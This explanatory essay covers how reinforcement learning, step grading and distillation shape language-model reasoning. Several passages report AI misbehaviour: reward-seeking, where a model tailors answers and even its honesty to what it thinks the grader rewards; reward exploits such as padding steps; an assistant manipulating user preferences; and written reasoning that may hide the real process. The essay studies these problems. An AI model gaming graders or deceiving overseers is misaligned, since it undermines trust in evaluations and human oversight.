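R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A chain of thought of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets a score of 0.95, which the software adds to the reward for the answer. No one checks whether R1's reasoning is right, but its wording now directly affects the reward.

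DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, language mixing got steadily worse during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower programming scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

R1's other changes had larger effects, as scores from successive stages show.

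| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% |
| Base model fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

The final model, R1, never regained R1-Zero's scores on the olympiad or the science questions. This fits the suspicion that imitating human-style reasoning limits a model, although DeepSeek attributes the low scores after fine-tuning to the small number of examples. R1 was far better at other things. For example, it followed formatting instructions 83.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

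DeepSeek used neural graders for general requests, which no program can check. The helpfulness grader read only the final reply, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety grader read the reasoning too. When training relied on the helpfulness grader, the rewards it gave kept rising while the model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage.

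### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning?

A fivefold rise in accuracy could mean that R1-Zero learned new ways to solve problems. It could also mean that the model now regularly finds solutions that its base model found only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving base and trained models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

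1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0.05% | 47.5% | 56% |

Training has tripled the accuracy of a single attempt, but the model has almost lost its ability to solve problem B.

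Yue and colleagues saw this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with base models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Over one training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference.

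With so many attempts, a base model might guess the right number. To check this, the researchers read the working for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, with only six problems per model, the base model had valid solutions for five and the trained model for four. The reversal also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

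In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's responses, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

Fine-tuning on R1's written reasoning, by contrast, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score at every number of attempts, so the model could solve problems it could not solve before. Of the two kinds of training compared, only the one that scored every token extended what the model could do. But the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger model, and the comparison does not show how R1 learned its reasoning.

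### Replies and newer evidence

Pass@k is an odd measure when k is large. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually solve every problem, given enough attempts. A base model that is right once in 256 attempts is also of little use unless someone can tell which attempt is right.

The length of training also matters. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites reports that prolonged training extends what a model can solve. Much of the evidence against this comes from short runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the matter settled after a three-dollar test of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when given 64 attempts at each. The trained model had undergone 200 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues left open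 whether much more training would eventually let a model solve problems its base could not.

Other replies concern what the base model already knows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which the base model had the component skills but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to new tasks. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a proposed reconciliation, in which reinforcement learning adds abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training tasks are difficult but within the model's reach. Likewise, in the parity experiments, the outcome reward could amplify written steps only after the model had learned them.

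Token limits also complicate the comparison. A base model can fail because it runs out of tokens before it answers, in which case training may only teach it to finish. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare. The test can still overcount them, because a base model with a 5% chance of success fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

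In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the tokens that account for the improvement from RL. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then let the original base model write the responses and intervened at selected positions. In the most successful version, they used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at only about 4% of positions.

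| How the response was written | Accuracy | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own most probable token wherever the models differed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word, the trained model's usual opening, produced a third of the improvement, apparently by steering the base model towards a more successful way of working. The later choices mattered more and also changed everything that followed them, so the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, though the base model still wrote 96% of it.

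This supports the view that the base model can already do most of the reasoning. But training did more than make the base model's most likely responses more frequent. Zhang and colleagues sampled in a way that favours responses with a high overall probability under the base model, but this did not reliably improve accuracy on AIME. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices either.

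The loss of variety seems avoidable. In 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture runs both models at every token, so it is more of a diagnostic tool than a practical method. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, changed the training instead. They started with a short phase that only lowered the probability of wrong responses, then switched to GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for GRPO alone, and also solved more problems over many attempts.

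For ordinary mathematics problems and fairly short runs, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the base model already has. Two further findings support this. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that separate reinforcement learning runs from one base model tend to improve performance on the same problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that even random or incorrect rewards have raised the mathematics scores of one family of models, although the models can't have learned new mathematics from such rewards.

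### Whether pretraining leaves room to explore

If reinforcement learning depends so heavily on the base model, token-by-token pretraining might still do harm by concentrating probability on the one continuation an author happened to write, leaving the model fewer alternatives to try.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Tencent in *Diversity or Precision?*. They first show that the per-token loss is mathematically a form of reinforcement learning, with each token as a complete episode. The reward is 1/p for the correct token, where p is its current probability, and 0 for any other. If the model gives the correct token, 12, a probability of 0.2, it would sample it one time in five and earn a reward of 5, so the average weight is 1, as in ordinary training.

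They then increased or decreased this reward during pretraining. Increasing it concentrated the models' predictions and decreasing it kept them more varied, but perplexity ended up about the same. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the models with more concentrated predictions did better, both at 4 billion parameters and in a 10-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token. Rewarding the correct token more strongly helped later exploration, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scoring every token hindered reasoning.

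### One number for thousands of tokens

An answer check that returns right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per rollout, and every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens per response, but the two models preferred different tokens at only around 250 positions in each mixed response.

Much of the misplaced credit cancels out between right and wrong responses. The trouble comes from phrases that merely accompany success.

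Suppose half of a model's responses to a question use a careful method and are right 75% of the time. The other half use a hasty one and are right 25% of the time. The careful responses happen to begin with "Okay, so". Overall accuracy is 50%, so the average advantage of a careful response is:

(0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.5

The phrase "Okay, so" gets the same weight as the useful steps, and both become more common. Once the model always answers correctly, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer makes the phrase more or less common, so it stays even if it never helped.

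Some researchers call such leftovers vestigial reasoning. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or deny loan applications, and the reward depended on a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. After training, the model made mostly the same decisions when the experimenters prevented it from writing any reasoning. The reasoning may have helped the model find the rule early on, but by the end the model could apply the rule in a single pass.

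Researchers disagree about how common this is. A length penalty would remove many useless tokens, so the problem should be worst in models like R1 that were trained without one. Useless phrases are also hard to recognize by reading them. Forcing the base model to write "Alright", which looks useless, raised accuracy by three points.

### Questions that give no signal

When every response in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. This happens often on hard questions with groups of 16, the size used to train R1-Zero.

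| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

R1-Zero's training used each question less than twice on average. If the model's success rate on a question had stayed at 0.1%, it would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing even one correct response to that question during the whole run. Progress on such questions therefore has to come from practice on easier ones.

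Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this with a small amount of supervised training. They give a model 256 attempts at each problem and select 20 problems near the edge of its ability. The model solves ten of these only after dozens of attempts and never solves the other ten, though it comes close. A teacher model writes solutions to all 20, and the model trains on them before returning to GRPO. The researchers repeat this cycle three times.

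Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The gain reflects both what the teacher supplied and how reinforcement learning built on it, but the training used very few worked solutions.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* finds that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can teach only when rewards are sparse. With a correct reward that also reflected partial progress, reinforcement learning taught behaviours that the base model would almost never have produced.

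### Learning to please the grader

Training that rewards only the final answer can't distinguish a model that solves the problem from one that works out what the checker will accept. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward and can happen without any reasoning about a grader. For example, a model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit.

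In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning. They wrote synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks about what graders and other authorities prefer. One copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two:

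grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Documents that only made comprehensions more familiar would affect both copies, so subtracting one rate from the other largely removes that effect.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small.

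The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's hardly did. A model like this could pass an honesty test simply because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

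To check the measure, the researchers tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its rewards. That version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model with weaker training of this kind.

These results show that reward-seeking grew during one run, but not that outcome rewards encourage it more than grades for each step would, since a model can also learn to write reasoning that a grader will score highly.

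A toy model in *Physics of RL*, a forum post, suggests one reason for the growth. In the model, a system can earn rewards either through skills specific to each training environment or by reasoning about what earns reward. If 100,000 training updates are split evenly across ten environments, each specific skill gets about 10,000 updates of practice, but with a thousand environments it gets only 100. Reasoning about the reward is useful in every environment, so it can gain from every update. With enough different environments, this reasoning outcompetes the specific skills in the model, even if it is very rare at first.

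*Physics of RL* therefore hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety it needs to emerge, and the boundary between emerging and not emerging is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. But arithmetic and careful checking also work across environments, so variety should strengthen the skills that developers want as well.

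## Grading the steps of the reasoning

Process supervision falls between scoring every token against a reference text and scoring only the final answer. The grader marks each step of the model's own solution without comparing it to a reference text, so it doesn't penalize unusual wording.

### A right answer with a wrong step

In one school arithmetic problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give a solution from a model they had trained on final answers alone. In short, it runs:

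1. Three outings a day with two masks each make 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer, 12, is right, but the second step is nonsense. An outcome reward would make both steps more likely. A step grader should pass the first step and fail the second.

Developers usually build such a grader by fine-tuning a language model to predict a label after each step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake count as right, and the mistake and all later steps count as wrong. This gave them 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

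The finished grader gives each step a probability of being right, and developers can multiply these into one score. If the two steps above get 0.98 and 0.1, the solution scores 0.098, while one that correctly says "two days" might score 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.95. Developers can use the grader to pick the best of many finished solutions, to pick the best next step while the model is still writing, or to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

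*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a cheaper method than human labelling. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts the right answers. If three of five completions are right, the step's label can be 0.6. But this method would miss Tyrion's error, because it measures whether a step leads to the right answer rather than whether the step is true. Almost any continuation from the second step ends in 12, so the label would be close to 1.

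### Early results

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a vote or a grader chose one. Annotators then looked for mistakes in solutions with the right answer.

| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
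|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as learning from human solutions, with one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. The reasoning was worse, but how much worse is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7% if only one did.

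The model that reasoned better had learned by imitating human solutions token by token, so the first two rows compare an outcome reward with an ordinary per-token loss, not with step grades. The last two rows isolate the effect of the step labels, which was small.

The likely reason is that the grader trained on answers had learned to judge steps. Its marks agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. Using this grader as the reward instead of the answer check also cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% in the model trained without human solutions. The researchers warn that these results may not carry over to other subjects, since wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics.

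*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems and far more data. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current grader rated highly. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

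The finished grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly from 100 solutions 72.9% of the time. On the same questions, a grader trained on answers was correct 63.8% of the time, and voting was correct 61.3% of the time.

These two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained small graders on identical solutions, using labels from the large step grader instead of annotators. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. The researchers think this also explains the earlier near-tie, because a little step supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

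Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. This is an easier test for the grader, because a model trained on the grader's rewards can learn which errors the grader misses.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step graders

DeepSeek's researchers tried step graders in large-scale reinforcement learning and list them among their failed attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*. They say such graders are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but the benefit in training didn't justify the extra computation.

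Apart from the model's tendency to exploit a learned grader, they give two reasons for their failure. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. They add that their failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

*VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step grades to GRPO while keeping the reliability of the answer check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the need for labels. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but the step marks also improve because checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome.

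Using only 3,200 labelled solutions, this grader scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. It beat every other trained step grader in the comparison but not o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The result builds on the effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed.

### How much harder it is to learn from outcomes

It seems obvious that a single number at the end must teach much less than a mark for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the difference can be modest. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of solutions, each labelled only with the total of its step rewards. The learner finds the step rewards that best add up to the totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the sum. It then uses these estimates as if they were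 real step grades. The extra error is at most about

H^1.5 × √(C × ln(number of candidate reward rules) / number of solutions)

where H is the number of steps. C measures coverage, meaning the largest factor by which the new model can favour a step compared with the model that wrote the data. At a given accuracy, doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the required number of solutions by at most eight, if C stays the same.

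That last condition is hard for language models to meet. C stays small if different solutions pass through the same situations, but if the situation is the whole text so far, two solutions that differ early on never share a situation again. If a model doubles the probability of each of 20 steps, the whole solution becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely, and C is at least that large. The usual guarantee for step grades also depends on C, so the comparison holds, but both guarantees are weak when C is this large.

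The theorem also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Its outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, so if each valid step were worth one point, Tyrion's solution would get one point out of two, whereas a real answer check gives it full marks.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions and has to discover good ones. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that rewarding only outcomes is often enough here too, but not always. They constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially with outcome rewards alone.

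*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a more moderate estimate, in which step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a checker of n-step solutions by a factor of about n/ln n. That factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

Jia and colleagues also prove a useful result about automatic step grades. The change in the chance of success that a step causes is a sound reward, while the chance of success itself may not be. Suppose a fixed model's chance of solving a problem is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first step, 0.9 after the second and 1 after the correct answer. The changes add up to the outcome minus the starting chance:

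0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1 − 0.5

Repeating the second step earns nothing because it doesn't change the chance. If the reward were the chance itself, the repetition would earn another 0.9. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025) warns of this kind of exploit, in which a model repeats valid steps or inserts meaningless ones.

### Chess analysis that a program can check

Some of DeepSeek's difficulties disappear when a program can check the steps. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this in chess. They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis gives a likely continuation and a chance of winning for three candidate moves, and ends with the most promising move.

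The models then trained on chess puzzles with GRPO. One version earned rewards only for a good move and the right format. The other also earned rewards when claims in its analysis, such as which piece a move captures, agreed with the rules or with the chess engine Stockfish. It earned a further reward for choosing the move rated highest in its own analysis.

| Model and training | Found the best move | Move matched its own analysis | Average error in winning chances |
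|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuned only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3, outcome reward | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45.2 points |
| Qwen3, graded claims too | 53.6% | 97.8% | 21.8 points |
| Llama, fine-tuned only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 34.6 points |
| Llama, outcome reward | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73.2 points |
| Llama, graded claims too | 54.5% | 98.5% | 28.6 points |

Outcome training more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis much worse. Grading the claims fixed the analysis without lowering accuracy, and each training step took only about 3% longer.

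Kim and colleagues conclude that the outcome-trained Llama contradicted its own analysis on nearly 70% of positions. Some of these apparent contradictions may be missing estimates, which count as errors of 100 points. If the estimates Llama still gave were as accurate as before, about 59% of its estimates would have to be missing to produce an average error of 73.2 points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended with an error of 100 points and 0% agreement, so it had apparently stopped giving estimates. Either way, a reader could no longer learn from the analysis why the model chose its move.

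The same thing happened in arithmetic. On GSM8K, outcome training raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the model's own working fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With graded steps, accuracy was 76.3% and 88.9% of answers matched the working.

The graded analysis also had more influence on the move. When the researchers edited the winning chances in the text so that the candidate moves ranked differently, the model with graded claims changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model with only the outcome reward. The training encouraged this, since one of its rewards was for following the analysis.

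These results depend on a rigid format from which a program can extract each claim. Grading free-form reasoning usually requires a language model. The researchers also tried this, using GPT-4o-mini to grade the analysis for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The model trained this way often wrote in an informal, thinking-aloud style, which the grader may have wrongly scored as careful thought. Two other language models rated this model's reasoning below that of the model whose claims a program had checked.

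### Tentative thoughts in long answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded free-form reasoning for factual accuracy. A language model split each response into claims and checked them against reference documents. The response earned the main reward only if the documents supported every claim. In one version the grader checked the whole chain of thought, in another only the answer, and in a third the model's summary of its own reasoning.

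Checking every claim in the reasoning helped on Facts Grounding, where the model answers from a document, but hurt on LongFact, where it answers from memory. The researchers suspect that the grader counted tentative or self-corrected thoughts as errors. Such a grader would find an error when a model considers one date, rejects it and settles on the right one, even though the model checked its answer well.

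The all-or-nothing reward would make this worse. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time. If the reasoning is graded too and brings the total to 50 claims, the pass rate falls to 8%. The safest strategy for the model would then be to write out less of its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues settled on grading the summary, but it didn't clearly score better than leaving the reasoning ungraded. The table gives the share of responses with no unsupported claims.

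| Model and training | Facts Grounding | FactScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 35.0% | 1.0% | 32.0% |
| MiMo-7B, reasoning ungraded | 82.3% | 21.2% | 43.0% |
| MiMo-7B, summary graded | 79.4% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1% | 5.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning ungraded | 82.4% | 44.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, summary graded | 79.4% | 44.2% | 73.0% |

FactScore and LongFact had only 100 questions each, and a refusal to answer counted as correct. The trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of the FactScore questions.

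### The case for supervising process

Some researchers want to grade steps for safety reasons, whatever the effect on accuracy. In *Supervise process, not outcomes*, the research organization Ought (2022) argues that judging the process is the only option for many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, because no one can wait for the outcome. Ought also argues that developers who do reward outcomes have to use a measure such as user ratings, which a capable enough system may learn to manipulate.

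Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that gradually steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If training rewards total satisfaction, this steering increases the reward. If a person instead judges each action when the assistant takes it, later changes in users' preferences don't affect the reward for that action.

This argument requires a grader that judges each step on its merits. Labels made by completing the solution from a given step and counting right answers are based on outcomes instead, so a step that tampers with the answer check would get an excellent label. Such labels make process supervision affordable, but they lose much of its safety advantage.

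Ought itself expects strong pressure to train on outcomes, since developers can almost always improve a measure by training the whole system on it. Lightman and colleagues hoped developers would instead be drawn to grading steps, because this safer method was also more accurate in their tests. But they tested it for choosing among solutions, and DeepSeek later had less encouraging results when using it in training. One reader replied to Ought's LessWrong post that people's limited time for supervision may be better spent specifying the desired outcome more carefully.

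Another objection is that a model may write its steps to raise its score. Adding up the step scores rewards padding a solution with extra steps. Multiplying probabilities instead favours solutions with few steps. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, while the same argument in three steps at 0.98 gives 0.94, so a model can gain by skipping the details that a reader would most want to check.

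A model may not have reached its answer through the steps it wrote, even if every step is correct. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't necessarily show the internal process, especially where a model might have reason to deceive, and that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's vectors. A step grader reads only the text. To find out whether the model relied on a step, researchers have to change that step and see whether the answer changes, as Kim and colleagues did with the winning chances.

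## Teacher scores on every token of the model's own reasoning

On-policy distillation doesn't need the labels that most step graders are trained on, because a stronger teacher model scores every token the student model writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) makes the strongest recent case for judging reasoning this closely.

### How a teacher scores a token

The score, which serves as the token's reward, is a difference of two logarithms:

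score = ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability for the token)

Suppose the student writes "3 × 4 = 11 , 11 + 5 = 16". Both models assign a probability to each token given everything the student wrote before it. Three of the tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, after "3 × 4 =" | 0.1 | 0.001 | −4.61 |
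| the comma | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| 16, at the end | 0.9 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Training with these scores as weights makes the wrong 11 much less likely. The comma becomes somewhat less likely, perhaps because the teacher gives "wait" a higher probability at that point. The 16 becomes slightly more likely, even though it is the wrong answer, because 11 + 5 is 16.

Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real rollout. A small Qwen3 model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

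This reward has a ceiling. If 11 and 12 are the only options after "3 × 4 =", the student gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.999, so 12 scores +0.10. The student's average score at that position is then:

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−4.61) ≈ −0.37

The student's average score is the negative of the KL divergence between the student and the teacher. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when the two models give the same probabilities. The student therefore can't get a high average score by exploiting a quirk of the grader, as it can with many learned graders. But matching the teacher maximizes the score even when the teacher is wrong.

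On-policy distillation also removes the mismatch that teacher forcing creates. In the example, the student has already written the 11, and the teacher's probabilities reflect how the teacher would continue from there. The student practices recovering from its own mistakes, if the teacher can recover from text it would not have written.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for successful distillation. The teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training, not just a higher benchmark score.

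### Cost and information

Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison from Qwen's developers. One of their models scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

In the lab's own experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60% after fine-tuning on 400,000 examples, then 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. By extending a trend line well beyond the data, the lab estimates that further fine-tuning would have needed 2 million examples to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation, depending on whether the teacher's solutions already existed.

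A second experiment compared on-policy distillation with outcome rewards more directly. The lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This saving applies to copying a skill that reinforcement learning has already found. The lab describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for strategies, and distillation as a shortcut for learning them once they are found.

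The lab attributes the speed to how much information the student gets from each rollout. An outcome reward supplies a fixed number of bits regardless of the rollout's length, while the information in a teacher's scores can grow with the number of tokens. The lab supports this with an experiment in which a student trained on 5,120 rollouts of a single mathematics prompt roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. A model trained repeatedly on one prompt with an outcome reward often just memorizes the answer.

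Still, a thousand scores don't necessarily carry a thousand times as much information as one. If the teacher and the student both give a token a probability of 0.99, its score is zero and the student learns nothing from it.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

A stronger teacher isn't always available, and the developers of the strongest model have none. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that receives extra information, typically the solution to the problem. This seems ideal because the teacher writes in the student's style and nearly always has the answer.

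Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how the solution changes what such a teacher writes. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps".

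| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Words of doubt fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens, so shorter responses explain only part of the drop in their total number. A model that can see the solution has little reason to express doubt about its approach.

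To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 of its own correct answers. The model wrote one set unguided, averaging about 12,000 tokens per answer, and the other with the full solution in view, averaging about 2,000. Its score on AIME 2024 was 54.8% before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on the unguided answers and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On 500 of the easier MATH problems, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively.

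The model wrote every answer in both sets, and all of them were correct. But the guided answers rely on a solution that the model doesn't have at test time, so it learned to sound sure without good reason. The guided answers were also one-sixth as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing shorter answers.

The damage also appeared when the teacher only scored the student's rollouts. On about 14,000 mathematics problems, GRPO with an outcome reward raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation with the full solution lowered it by about 40%. Removing the chain of thought from the teacher's copy of the solution reduced the drop, but the student still scored below its starting point. Qwen3-8B lost about 12% and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B about 46%.

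The divergence between teacher and student was largest at words of doubt, where it was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average. The training produced a model that counted 1,000 ways to fill a small grid with digits. It had worked out that the top row must add up to 8 but did not use this constraint. The model trained with GRPO used the constraint, checked its work several times and got the right answer, 45.

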